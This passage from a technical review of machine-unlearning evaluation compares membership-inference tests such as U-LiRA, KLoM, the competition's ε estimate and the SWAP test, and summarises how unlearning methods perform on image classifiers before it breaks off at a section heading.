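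An attack accuracy of 50% is the right target only if the forgotten and unseen images are of the same kind. In the competition, the forget set contained faces from only two of the ten age groups, so a classifier might separate it from the test set without relying on memorization. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore ran the attack on both unlearned and retrained models and took the difference in accuracy. They repeated this on 500 models of each kind, but the results varied too much for them to draw firm conclusions about how this measure relates to their own.

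Other population tests train the classifier to separate retained images from test images, then apply it to the forget set. The classifier is not trained on any unlearned images, so it may fail to recognize them simply because they look like neither group in its training data.

The main weakness of population tests is that they apply one rule to every image. Images differ in difficulty, so a logit of 2 is suspiciously high for an image on which retrained models average 0 but suspiciously low for one on which they average 5. Undershooting and overshooting also require opposite rules. Suppose half the forget set resembles the first image in the example and half resembles the second, while the logits of unseen images follow N(0,1). The best single cut-off, about 1.3, correctly sorts images into forgotten and unseen 64 percent of the time. An attacker who knows whether unlearning tends to undershoot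 or overshoot on each image can use a cut-off of 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second, and is right 84 percent of the time.

### U-LiRA

A *per-example test* fits a separate rule to each image. U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues' adaptation of LiRA to unlearning, works as follows for a single image:

1. Draw a training set that includes the image, and train an original model on it.
2. Unlearn the image, and record the unlearned model's logit for the right class.
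3. Retrain without the image, and record the retrained model's logit.
4. Repeat with new training sets until there are enough logits of each kind, then fit a normal curve to each group.
5. Record the logit o of the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at o.

With means μ and standard deviations σ, and the subscripts u for unlearned and r for retrained, the probability that the model has unlearned the image is

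N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(o; μ_r, σ_r²)]

where N(o; μ, σ²) is the height of the curve at o. If the result is above one half, the attacker concludes that the image was in the training data and that the model has since unlearned it.

Suppose the model under test gives the first image a logit of 1.5. At that logit, the unlearned curve has a height of 0.352 and the retrained curve 0.130, so the probability that the model was unlearned rather than retrained is 0.352/(0.352 + 0.130), or 0.73. The same logit on the second image would give a probability of 0.007, because unlearned models almost never score that high on it. If unlearning were perfect, the two curves would coincide, the probability would be one half for every logit, and the attacker would be right half the time.

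The attacker in U-LiRA knows the training procedure, the unlearning method and the kind of data involved. Few real attackers know this much. Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that privacy is about the worst case, and that unlearning papers rarely specify a weaker attacker their method is meant to stop.

Following the five steps separately for every image would take too much computation, so Hayes and colleagues shared models between images. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. From each network they then unlearned 40 different forget sets, one at a time, each with 200 images from the same class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models, half used as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, 128 shadow models that had unlearned it supplied one curve, and 128 that had never trained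 on it supplied the other. The second group had unlearned other images, so the researchers didn't have to retrain models just for this comparison.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the normal curve used in U-LiRA fits real outputs reasonably well but not perfectly, and said it was unclear how much error this causes. The shared version of U-LiRA also relies on random forget sets, whereas a real request might concern a group of closely related images.

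### The competition's estimate of ε

The 2023 competition also tested each image separately, but it used the attacker's error rates to estimate the ε in the definition of unlearning. The organizers explained the method in *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023).

Consider any rule that sorts models into "unlearned" and "retrained" by their logit on one image. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of retrained models that the rule puts among the unlearned ones. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of unlearned models that it puts among the retrained ones. An unlearned model therefore lands in the "unlearned" group with probability 1 − FNR, and a retrained model lands there with probability FPR. If the method is (ε,δ)-unlearning, these probabilities must satisfy

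1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives a value that it cannot be below. The same argument for the "retrained" group gives another, and the estimate is the larger of the two:

ε̂ = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

For the first image, with δ at zero and a cut-off at 1, 16 percent of retrained models fall above the cut-off and 16 percent of unlearned models fall below it, so ε̂ is ln(0.841/0.159), or about 1.67. Moving the cut-off to 2 puts half of the unlearned models on the wrong side, but only 2.3 percent of the retrained ones. The second term becomes ln(0.5/0.0228), so ε̂ rises to about 3.09. The cut-off at 2 makes more mistakes overall, but its "unlearned" labels are nearly always right, and a low ε would also rule out that level of certainty.

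The organizers tried many cut-offs for each image and kept the one that gave the highest ε̂. They also tried pairs of cut-offs, because some methods produce outputs that cluster too tightly. For example, if the outputs of retrained models follow N(0,1) and those of unlearned models follow N(0, 0.1²), the two distributions have the same mean, and the best single cut-off classifies 70 percent of the models correctly. Two cut-offs, one on each side of the cluster, classify 90 percent correctly.

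The number of models limits how high ε̂ can go. For the two exact curves of the first image, ε̂ has no maximum at δ = 0. It is about 4.8 with the cut-off at 3 and keeps growing as the cut-off moves further out, where almost every logit comes from an unlearned model. But with 512 models of each kind, as in the competition, usually no more than one or two retrained models have logits above 3. The organizers discarded any rule with exactly one error rate of zero because they suspected that the zero came from having too few models. The smallest usable error rate is therefore 1/512, which caps ε̂ at ln 511, or about 6.2. The exception is a rule that separates the two groups perfectly, for which they set ε̂ to infinity. On the first image, the estimate would usually be about 5. With only 20 models of each kind, the cap would be 2.9, so testing with fewer models can make a bad method look better.

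Each image then earns points according to its ε̂. The organizers divided the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5 and awarded

H = 2 / 2^n

where n is the number of the bin. The scoring document counts bins from 1, so an ε̂ below 0.5 earns 1 point, the next bin earns 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. (A formula in the later competition report, if taken literally, counts from 0 and would double every score.) An ε̂ of 1.67 would earn 0.125, and 3.09 about 0.016. Both images of the example would earn almost nothing, because the direction of an error makes no difference and errors cannot cancel.

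The forgetting score F is the average of H over the forget set. The final score is F multiplied by two accuracy ratios. Each is the unlearned models' accuracy divided by the retrained models', one measured on the retain set and the other on the test set.

Each image is tested separately, but averaging the results can hide failures on some of them. A method that leaves every image with an ε̂ of 0.7 gets an F of 0.5, the same as a method that unlearns half the images almost perfectly and fails completely on the rest. The second method is much worse for the people whose images it fails to unlearn. The organizers considered using the highest ε̂ in the forget set instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would make methods hard to tell apart, since many are similarly bad in the worst case.

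Choosing the best cut-off and measuring its errors on the same models also exaggerates the attacker's success. When Triantafillou and colleagues measured the errors on fresh models instead, the forgetting scores rose a little, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the attacker with a direct measure of distance. *KLoM*, the KL divergence of margins, compares the distribution of outputs from retrained models with the distribution from unlearned models, one image at a time. The margin measures how strongly a network favors the right class over the others, and in the example the logit can stand in for it. When both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

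(μ_r − μ_u)² / 2σ²

This is 2 for the first image and 2 for the second. The average is also 2, because squaring removes the sign.

Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models without the forget set. They train another 100 on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. For every image, they limit the margins to between −100 and 100, sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins, and calculate the divergence between the two histograms. A bin that is empty in only one histogram would make the divergence infinite, so they give it a probability of 0.00001, which keeps the divergence below about 12. They do this for images in the forget, retain and validation sets, and report the 95th percentile for each set, the level that the worst 5 percent of images exceed.

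*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) uses the same numbers of models and the same percentile. In its experiments, the original models, before any unlearning, resembled retrained ones on validation images but differed greatly from them on the forget set, as a working measure should show.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reduces the computation by using ten models for each distribution and ten bins, but ten values make a crude histogram. With 100 models, one retrained output in a bin that contains no unlearned outputs adds about 0.07 to the divergence. With ten models and the same minimum probability, it would add about 0.9, so chance alone could produce a large score.

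KLoM also heavily penalizes unlearned models whose outputs vary too little. For the tight cluster with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the exact divergence is 47, far above the cap, even though the averages match. It is this large because the formula measures how surprising the retrained outputs would be if they came from the unlearned models, and most retrained outputs lie far outside the cluster.

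#### A useless network that passes U-LiRA

Georgiev and colleagues argue for KLoM partly because a ruined network can get a perfect U-LiRA score. Suppose an unlearning method damages networks so badly that they all give a logit of 7 for any image. The attacker learns from the shadow models that unlearned models always give 7 and retrained models give something else. It then finds a 7 for every image it tests and always answers "unlearned", which is right for images the target has unlearned and wrong for images the target has never seen. The attacker's accuracy is therefore 50 percent, the score of perfect unlearning. A network that answers at random also passes, because it treats forgotten and unseen images alike.

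KLoM compares the wrecked network with retrained ones, whose logits are far from 7, and gives it a score close to the maximum. The competition's ε̂ would also detect the problem. The comparison must also include images outside the forget set. A network that drew its logits at random from N(0,1) would have a perfect KLoM of zero on both example images, because the retrained models are just as uncertain about them. It would fail on the many validation images that retrained models classify with confidence.

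Georgiev and colleagues brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50 percent by raising the step size of gradient ascent too far, but validation accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. A U-LiRA result is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of utility. Before running the attack, Hayes and colleagues discard models that fail the unlearning method's own success criteria.

The feature of U-LiRA that lets a ruined network pass can also be an advantage. Suppose extra training during a repair step makes a network slightly more confident about every image, including unseen ones. KLoM and ε̂ would count this against the method on each forgotten image, even if no trace of the image remained. U-LiRA wouldn't, because confidence would have risen on both forgotten and unseen images. U-LiRA is thus closer to a test of whether a forgotten image can be distinguished from unseen ones, while KLoM tests whether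 the model matches a retrained one. U-LiRA also gives an accuracy for each target model, whereas KLoM describes what a method does on average over many runs.

### Unlearning as a cryptographic game

An attack's accuracy can also mislead when the forget and test sets happen to differ. The attack may then score above or below 50 percent on a retrained model, even though retraining removes the forget set completely. To address this, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, borrowed a device from cryptography, where researchers define a system's security through a game between a challenger and an adversary.

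The game divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and images that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and must guess which. For each division of the data, the adversary's score is how often it answers "forget set" when the images come from the forget set, minus how often it gives that answer when they come from the test set. The *advantage* is the absolute value of the average score over all possible divisions. The *unlearning quality* is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible adversary.

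Retraining always scores a perfect 1 by this definition. Nobody can try every division, but Tu and colleagues prove that two are enough to preserve this property if the second exchanges the forget and test sets of the first. They call this the *SWAP test*. Suppose an attacker answers "forget set" whenever the network is confident, and a retrained model is confident about 60 percent of the forget set but 40 percent of the test set, only because the forget set happens to contain easier images. The attacker's advantage is then 0.2, and an ordinary attack on this division alone would have wrongly indicated a leak. After the exchange, the easier images are in the test set. The retrained model is the same, since it used neither set, so the advantage is −0.2 and cancels the first. Two divisions chosen at random aren't enough, because an adversary can exploit their overlap to get an advantage of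 1 even against retraining.

The framework also connects to the formal definition. For an (ε,δ)-unlearning method whose guarantee covers every division of the data, Tu and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, the limit on the advantage is 0.10, so the quality is at least 0.90. When ε reaches 1.1, the limit is 1, the largest advantage possible, so it no longer constrains the quality. Tu and colleagues tested differentially private training with ε between 50 and 600. They confirmed that quality falls as ε rises, but these values are far above the range where the limit is informative.

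The quality score depends on how strong the attacks are. On CIFAR-10 without private training, retraining scored 0.993, close to the ideal, but a model that had undergone no unlearning still scored 0.587. A score of 0.6 on this scale could therefore mean that almost nothing has been removed. The best of the four kinds of attack that Tu and colleagues tried had an advantage of only 0.413 against the model without unlearning, so it was correct about 71 percent of the time. They attribute that model's high score partly to the weakness of current attacks, which classify each image separately and ignore relations between images.

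### Why a failed attack proves little

The definition of unlearning covers every possible way of telling the models apart, but a tester can try only a few. Apart from sampling error, a successful attack proves that the unlearned and retrained models differ, while a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not detect a difference. Likewise, ε̂ estimates only a lower bound on the true ε. More attacks can raise that bound but can never provide an upper bound.

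In the example, the best single cut-off gives an advantage of 0.28 across the two kinds of image, while a separate cut-off for each kind gives 0.68. The corresponding quality scores are 0.72 and 0.32, even though the models and images are the same.

Testing an attack before unlearning doesn't show how well it will work afterwards. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA and their baseline population attack performed similarly on models before unlearning, both with accuracies above 78 percent. U-LiRA did better only once unlearning had changed the models' outputs, so a tester who had checked only the original models would have had no reason to prefer it.

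KLoM has a similar limit, although it involves no attacker. It compares the output for the right class on one image at a time. Two groups of models could agree on every image but differ in how their outputs vary together across images, or in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Weights may also hold traces of the deleted data that don't show up in the outputs. Hayes and colleagues do not consider U-LiRA the best possible attack on every method, and they encourage a search for mathematical limits on how well any attack could do.

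An attack can succeed even when the network no longer recognizes the image, as happens through the Streisand effect on the second image of the example.

### How many models each test needs

More reliable tests generally need more models. The table lists how many each test needs for one unlearning method and one set of tuning choices. "Original" models are those trained before unlearning, including those trained on random halves of the data.

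| Test | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance, accuracy gap or relearning time | 1 | 1 or more | 1 |
| Population test without shadow models | 1 | None, or 1 for reference | 1 |
| SWAP test, Tu and colleagues | 2 | None | 2, plus shadow models for some attacks |
| KLoM, Georgiev and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ε̂, as used in the 2023 competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |
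| U-LiRA, smaller version by Georgiev and colleagues | 50 | None | 2,000 |
| U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues | 256 | None | 10,240 |
| ε̂, fullest version by Triantafillou and colleagues | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |

The totals are not directly comparable because unlearning takes much less computation than training. The 10,240 unlearned models behind U-LiRA came from only 256 training runs, and all 200 of KLoM's runs have to finish before the comparison can begin. A tester can reuse the original and retrained models to test other unlearning methods, as long as the forget set stays the same.

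The last row of the table comes from repeating the whole procedure 20 times, with 1,024 new models of each kind each time, to measure how much the score varies. Triantafillou and colleagues also tried versions that need less computation. In one, they trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once and reran only the unlearning. In another, they drew repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind. Both gave similar scores and the same ranking of methods. The competition's version, which used a single original model, saved more computation but scored Fanchuan too low.

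Tuning multiplies the computation needed. Triantafillou and colleagues chose the older methods' settings by the final score, to give those methods a fair chance against the competition entries. For methods with three settings and three values of each, this meant testing 27 combinations, each with ten rounds of 512 unlearned models, or about 138,000 unlearned models per method. They acknowledge that this is often impractical.

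Running any of the larger tests for a single deletion request would defeat the purpose of unlearning, because retraining once would take less computation than the test. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest testing a method thoroughly once and then using it for many requests. That works only if the method performs about as well on new forget sets and new data as it did in the test.

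## How well do the methods pass these tests on image classifiers?

How well a method does on image classifiers depends heavily on the test. Several older methods look nearly perfect under a population test but clearly leak information about the forgotten data under a per-example one. Some newer methods do better, but researchers have tested few of them as strictly.

### Older methods under U-LiRA

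Hayes and colleagues used their 10,240 unlearned models to compare the two kinds of test. They tuned seven methods: gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, NegGrad+, SCRUB, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, CF-k and EU-k. The images to be unlearned all came from CIFAR-10's dog class.

SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning did best, cutting the population attack's accuracy from over 78 percent to below 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. If the population attack is right 54 percent of the time, for example, U-LiRA is right 58 to 62 percent of the time. U-LiRA was much more accurate than the population attack on all seven methods. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a population test may be good enough for choosing between two methods even though it underestimates how much each one leaks.

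U-LiRA can underestimate a leak because it assumes that outputs follow a normal curve. For one CIFAR-10 image whose outputs had a skewed, long-tailed distribution, U-LiRA was right only 50.1 percent of the time. Using a curve that fit the data more closely raised this to 55.6 percent.

The averages also hide large differences between images. For each of the 5,000 dog images, Hayes and colleagues took 100 models that had unlearned it and compared U-LiRA's estimated probability of membership before and after unlearning. CF-k, which they ran on only the last block of the network, barely changed the estimate for most images. The other methods lowered it for most images, but every method raised it for some. When they repeated the SCRUB experiment on two other classes, the risk again fell for most images and stayed high for a few.

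Chance also affects the test result. For one image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the data. U-LiRA gave an average membership probability above 0.9 but was wrong about ten of the models. A developer who unlearns and tests only once could get one of those ten.

These networks probably leaked more than a well-trained classifier would. Each was trained on half of CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping images, which is usually done to discourage memorization) and reached only 73 percent accuracy on test images. This affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between attacks, since both were run on the same networks.

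### Privacy of the retained images

Researchers studying heuristic unlearning usually ignore the privacy of people whose data remain in the training set. Hayes and colleagues also ran U-LiRA on retained images and found that SCRUB, NegGrad+, CF-k and ℓ1-sparse unlearning each made a substantial share of them easier to identify as training data than before. The share was more than half for SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, and nearly 70 percent for NegGrad+.

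The repair step is probably the cause, because it trains the network again on the retained images. The network then fits those images more closely, and membership attacks exploit a close fit. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of others who made no request. The percentages count every image whose risk rose, even slightly, so they do not mean that 70 percent of the retained images became easy to attack.

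Hayes and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the attacker must sort images into retained, forgotten and unseen. The attack was no less accurate than on the easier task. It recognized retained images easily, and most of its mistakes came from confusing forgotten images with unseen ones.

One suggested remedy is to carry out the repair step with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example. Using it only in the original training does not seem to be enough. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) tested unlearning on networks already trained with differential privacy, using a likelihood-ratio attack that relies on altered copies of each image to make the audit more efficient. Most of the approximate methods failed to protect both the unlearned and the retained examples satisfactorily.

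This result is less surprising given that a differential privacy guarantee covers later processing of the model only if that processing doesn't use the training data again. Most unlearning methods do use the data again, in the erase step, the repair step or both.

### The competition entries against older methods

Hayes and colleagues did not test any of the 2023 competition entries. Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of them with fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB, random labeling, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse unlearning on the age predictor. They used the per-example ε̂ and its forgetting score F, with 1,024 new models of each kind in each of ten rounds.

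Several entries beat the older methods, both on forgetting alone and after adjustment for utility. Sebastian and Forget had the two highest forgetting scores. SCRUB kept high accuracy on retained and test images but forgot poorly, and fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score.

The entrants had an advantage because they could submit code, see its score on a public leaderboard and try again for almost three months. The organizers limited this advantage by hiding the details of their attacks, using a new forget set for the final ranking and tuning the older methods on the final score. The entries' lead over the older methods is therefore good evidence of progress on this measure, but weaker evidence of progress on others, since the older methods were often designed for a different measure.

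The accuracy gap correctly showed that fine-tuning performed poorly, but it tracked the forgetting score badly among the other methods. A developer choosing among them by accuracy gap could easily pick one that leaves many individual images exposed.

Sebastian lost more of its score to the utility adjustment than any other method. The adjustment is fairly lenient. A method with twice a rival's F would still tie with that rival if its accuracy on both retained and test images fell to 71 percent of the retrained model's, a loss few developers would accept in a product. Kookmin and Seif kept high accuracy on retained images but lost it on test images, while Forget did worse on retained images than on test images.

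Scores for single images varied widely even among the best methods. Fine-tuning left several images with an ε̂ near the maximum of about 6, while Forget left very few above 4. Some images scored near the maximum for all twelve methods, but otherwise the methods often failed on different images, and the hardest images differed between Sebastian and Forget.

#### Moving the methods to a second dataset

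A method that needs extensive tuning for every new dataset saves little computation. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore tested the methods on a second dataset, FEMNIST, which contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. To make the transfer as easy as they could, they cut FEMNIST to the size of the face dataset, used the same kind of network and again removed all the images from chosen people, 467 in total.

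With its settings unchanged, Sebastian was by far the best method. The organizers then allowed light tuning, with three values for each of up to three settings. Some competition entries still beat the older methods, but random labeling, one of the simplest methods, overtook several of the entries. The organizers found no settings in this range that worked well for Fanchuan, the competition winner. They point out that more extensive tuning might have helped, so the experiment measures how easily a method can be reused rather than how well it could do with more tuning.

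Components of one method did not reliably improve another. Putting Seif's repair step into Kookmin raised the score slightly when the organizers tried it, but the same change made Fanchuan worse. Fanchuan alternates between erasing and repairing, which may make it more sensitive to changes in the size of the repair steps.

### Eighteen methods on five datasets

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Deep Unlearn*, testing 18 methods on five image datasets. They used a ResNet-18 on all five datasets and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on four, giving nine combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, they trained ten original models from different starting weights and unlearned a random 10 percent of the training images. They tuned each method with 300 trials to avoid the common practice of comparing a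 new method with badly tuned alternatives.

The 18 methods included seven competition entries. One of these, *convolution transpose*, is the fifth-placed entry that Triantafillou and colleagues had left out. It transposes the weight arrays in the convolutional layers, which scrambles what the layers detect, then trains the network on the retain set.

Cadet and colleagues scored the methods in two ways. *Retention deviation* adds up the relative differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the retain, forget and test sets. *Indiscernibility* comes from a population test and equals 1 when the attack does no better than guessing. For each combination, they sorted the methods into best, middle and worst groups on each score.

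Kookmin, also called Masked Small Gradients, was in the best group for retention deviation in eight of the nine combinations and for indiscernibility in all nine. Convolution transpose was in the best group seven times for retention deviation and nine times for indiscernibility, and fine-tuning was there eight and six times. NegGrad+ was in the best group five times on each score, and gradient ascent was never in it on either. Influence unlearning failed to produce ten usable models in six of the combinations, and Fisher forgetting failed to do so in all nine.

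The methods differ most clearly on CIFAR-100, because networks trained on it memorize so much. The table gives averages for the ResNet-18 and uses the competition names for the entries. Accuracies are in percent, and the ideal attack accuracy is 50 percent.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Population attack accuracy | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
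| Original | 98 | 98 | 56 | 73 | – |
| Retrained | 100 | 55 | 55 | 49 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 50 | 5.2 |
| Convolution transpose | 99 | 53 | 53 | 49 | 11.8 |
| Fanchuan | 98 | 54 | 55 | 54 | 3.0 |
| Kookmin | 91 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Sebastian | 97 | 47 | 46 | 50 | 4.3 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 3.8 |
| SalUn | 98 | 49 | 51 | 49 | 10.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 49 | 12.1 |
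| CF-k | 100 | 83 | 56 | 63 | 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 55 | 40.0 |

Kookmin held the attack to 50 percent here, but its test accuracy was 17 points below the retrained model's. The attack couldn't distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones because Kookmin's model classified both equally badly. Kookmin still tied for first on retention deviation overall, because the ranking counts how often a method reaches the best group, not how far it falls short otherwise.

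Some of the nine combinations were also very easy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack was right only 51 percent of the time against the original ResNet-18, which had unlearned nothing. That model's total retention deviation was 0.01, so a method could score well on MNIST by leaving the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 55 percent of the time before unlearning, far below the 78 percent in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. Cadet and colleagues had trained on more images, with augmentation, and their networks had memorized less.

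The population attack also raised false alarms. Cadet and colleagues repeated it on the ten retrained models for CIFAR-100 and counted how often it labeled each forget-set image as forgotten. None of these models had been trained on the images, yet for the ResNet-18 the attack labeled 10 percent of them as forgotten all ten times. Coin tosses would have produced that result for about 0.1 percent. The labels evidently depended on something about the images themselves, such as their difficulty, which a per-example test takes into account.

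Cadet and colleagues also ran U-LiRA on the methods that did best against the population attack, but only with ResNets on CIFAR-10. They concluded that Kookmin and convolution transpose resisted it. This is the best result for any heuristic method in these comparisons, and it doesn't contradict Hayes and colleagues, who tested neither method. But it comes from 640 unlearned models instead of 10,240, and from a dataset on which the original networks leaked little to the weaker attack. Cadet and colleagues warn that such methods are only as strong as the attacks tried on them. They tested only random forget sets and a single deletion request.

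### Traces that output tests miss

All these tests examine the outputs of one finished model. Some later studies look inside the network instead, or compare the model before and after unlearning.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most suppressed information about a class without deleting it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. After finding the features specific to a class, they adjusted the unlearned network's internal activity while it ran to try to restore what unlearning had taken away. If they could restore it, the method had only suppressed the information.

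This matters most when the goal is to remove a whole class, because if a developer publishes the network's weights, others might be able to recover the class from them. It matters less when deletion requests cover only scattered images. If 200 dog pictures are removed from a dataset that contains thousands, a network retrained without them would still learn features for dogs, so finding those features after unlearning doesn't show that the method failed.

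Comparing a model before and after an update can also suggest which data was deleted. Suppose a network gives the right label for a photograph a probability of 0.99 before the update and 0.85 after it, while its outputs on similar photographs hardly change. Anyone who kept the old version can guess that the photograph was deleted. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because retraining without the photograph could cause the same drop. The (ε,δ) definition doesn't cover an observer who also has the original model either, because it only compares unlearned models with retrained ones.

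Researchers have used this weakness to audit unlearning. According to *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2024), a method called EMU simulates many deletions, records how each one changes the model, and trains another model to infer attributes of the deleted data from those changes. *TAPE* (2025) uses the difference between the model's outputs before and after a deletion to estimate how much information about the deleted data has been removed. It needs only the unlearning process, with no special preparation during the original training.

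Unlike U-LiRA, these audits measure how much a model changes between versions, without comparing that change to the effect of retraining. A large change shows that unlearning did something, but it might be smaller or larger than the change retraining would have caused. An attacker can use a large change in either case. A company that replaces a public model after each deletion request may therefore reveal more about the deleted data than if it processed many requests together.

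### Does fine-tuning work?

The studies disagree most about fine-tuning on the retain set. In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on six datasets, including photographs of house numbers, skin-cancer images and news articles. They found that methods based on retraining or fine-tuning can unlearn effectively. Methods that work against the original training, such as gradient ascent, failed and damaged the model. Methods based on Fisher information or the Hessian also failed to remove the data, even when they came with a formal certificate.

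Only the finding about fine-tuning conflicts with the earlier work. Gradient ascent also did badly in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues and in those of Cadet and colleagues, where it cut the test accuracy of CIFAR-100 networks by more than half. The problems with Fisher and Hessian methods are consistent with the failures of Fisher forgetting and influence unlearning in *Deep Unlearn*. Fine-tuning, however, had the lowest forgetting score in the competition report and did poorly against U-LiRA in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues.

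The disagreement arises partly because "fine-tuning" covers very different amounts of training, and a study that fine-tunes heavily will get better results from the method than one that makes a single light pass. The competition's baseline made one pass through the retain set, after thirty passes in the original training, and its accuracy on the forget set stayed eight points too high. Cadet and colleagues let their tuning procedure choose the length, and on the ResNet-18 fine-tuning took between 12 and 23 percent as long as retraining. On CIFAR-100 this lowered forget-set accuracy from 98 percent to 55, the same as the retrained model's. The tuning procedure probably favored steps large enough to push the weights well away from where they started, so that fine-tuning became a partial restart.

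But the settings can't explain everything. Hayes and colleagues also tuned the method and allowed it up to ten passes, compared with a little over 80 in the original training. That is a similar share to the shortest runs in *Deep Unlearn*, yet U-LiRA still did much better than the population attack. Cadet and colleagues found fine-tuning weaker on indiscernibility than on accuracy, and they credit only Kookmin and convolution transpose with resisting U-LiRA. On CIFAR-100, they used only the population attack on the fine-tuned networks.

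A more fundamental difference between the measures is that Ye and colleagues' audit, designed to be practical, uses no retrained models for comparison and avoids training large numbers of shadow models. It is inspired by proofs of ignorance, which aim to establish that someone does not know something. A fine-tuned network could plausibly pass such an audit while still classifying a photograph with slightly more confidence than retrained networks do. U-LiRA and ε̂ can detect this difference because they use many models to estimate the normal range of outputs for that one photograph, but an audit without such a reference would have difficulty doing so.

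Ye and colleagues also report that retraining and fine-tuning can succeed even when the target data remain in the original dataset. If that means the network trained on those data again, it could not count as unlearned by the retraining standard, however little information about them it appeared to retain. Their audit would then be testing whether the network shows signs of retaining that information, which is a weaker requirement than matching a model that never used the data.

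The results therefore probably conflict mainly because the studies use different measures, and secondarily because they use different amounts of fine-tuning. If so, long, well-tuned fine-tuning can hide the forget set from simple attacks, but the evidence does not support relying on it against an attacker who can study each image separately. Running U-LiRA on the fine-tuned networks that passed the audit by Ye and colleagues would test this explanation directly.

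## Why are some examples forgotten too little and others too much?

An unlearning method should move the network's output on each forgotten example to the value that retraining would give it. That value differs from one example to the next and isn't available to the method. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. Most methods run for the same number of steps on the whole forget set, so they tend to stop short of the target on some examples (undershooting) and go past it on others (overshooting).

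For example, suppose each step of gradient ascent on a two-class network lowers the logit by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class, and two photographs of dogs both start at p = 0.99. A retrained model would give 0.95 to the first photograph, which is ordinary, and only 0.3 to the second, which shows a dog in an odd pose. If the photographs don't affect each other, gradient ascent reaches the first target after about 82 steps and the second after about 106. Stopping at step 82 leaves the odd photograph at 0.95, stopping at step 106 pushes the ordinary one down to 0.3, and stopping anywhere in between misses both targets.

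Retained examples also have a target loss, which is the loss they would have after retraining without the forget set. Many methods assume that retraining would raise the loss on the forget set and leave the loss on the retain set unchanged, but Georgiev and colleagues point out that either assumption can be false. If the retain set contains images much like the forgotten ones, a retrained model may do almost as well on the forgotten images as the original model did. It may also do slightly worse on the similar retained images, because it was trained on fewer images like them.

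Terminology varies between papers. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) uses "over-unlearning" for harm to the retained data, which is a different failure from forgetting an example too much.

### Overshooting in practice

Georgiev and colleagues tracked this problem in SCRUB, which pushes the network away from its original outputs on the forget set. For a sample of CIFAR-10 images, they fitted a normal curve to the outputs of retrained models. As SCRUB ran, they calculated how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. The likelihood peaked at different times for different images, and for many forgotten images it then fell as SCRUB pushed their outputs past the retrained models' outputs. SCRUB was also sensitive to step size, since the largest step size that kept KLoM at a tolerable level was less than ten times the smallest.

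Hayes and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 planted ones, including 100 strings of random characters, then tried to unlearn the strings by fine-tuning on the rest. U-LiRA was least accurate at detecting the strings after two passes. Its accuracy rose from the third pass and was back to its pre-unlearning level by the tenth, because the strings' losses had become conspicuously high.

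### Randomness is a separate problem

Better stopping times would not solve everything, because training and unlearning are both random. Suppose the logits for an image average 0 for both unlearned and retrained models, so the method neither undershoots nor overshoots on average. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2 for unlearned models but 1 for retrained ones, about one unlearned model in twenty will give a logit above 4 or below −4. Retrained models almost never give such logits, so U-LiRA would assign a probability of over 99 percent to the model having been unlearned rather than retrained.

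This is why U-LiRA was wrong about some of the 100 models in which Hayes and colleagues unlearned the same image, changing only the order of the data. Results for many of the other dog images also varied widely between runs. A person's privacy after unlearning therefore depends partly on the random seed, even when the method and its settings stay the same.

### Stopping each example at its own target

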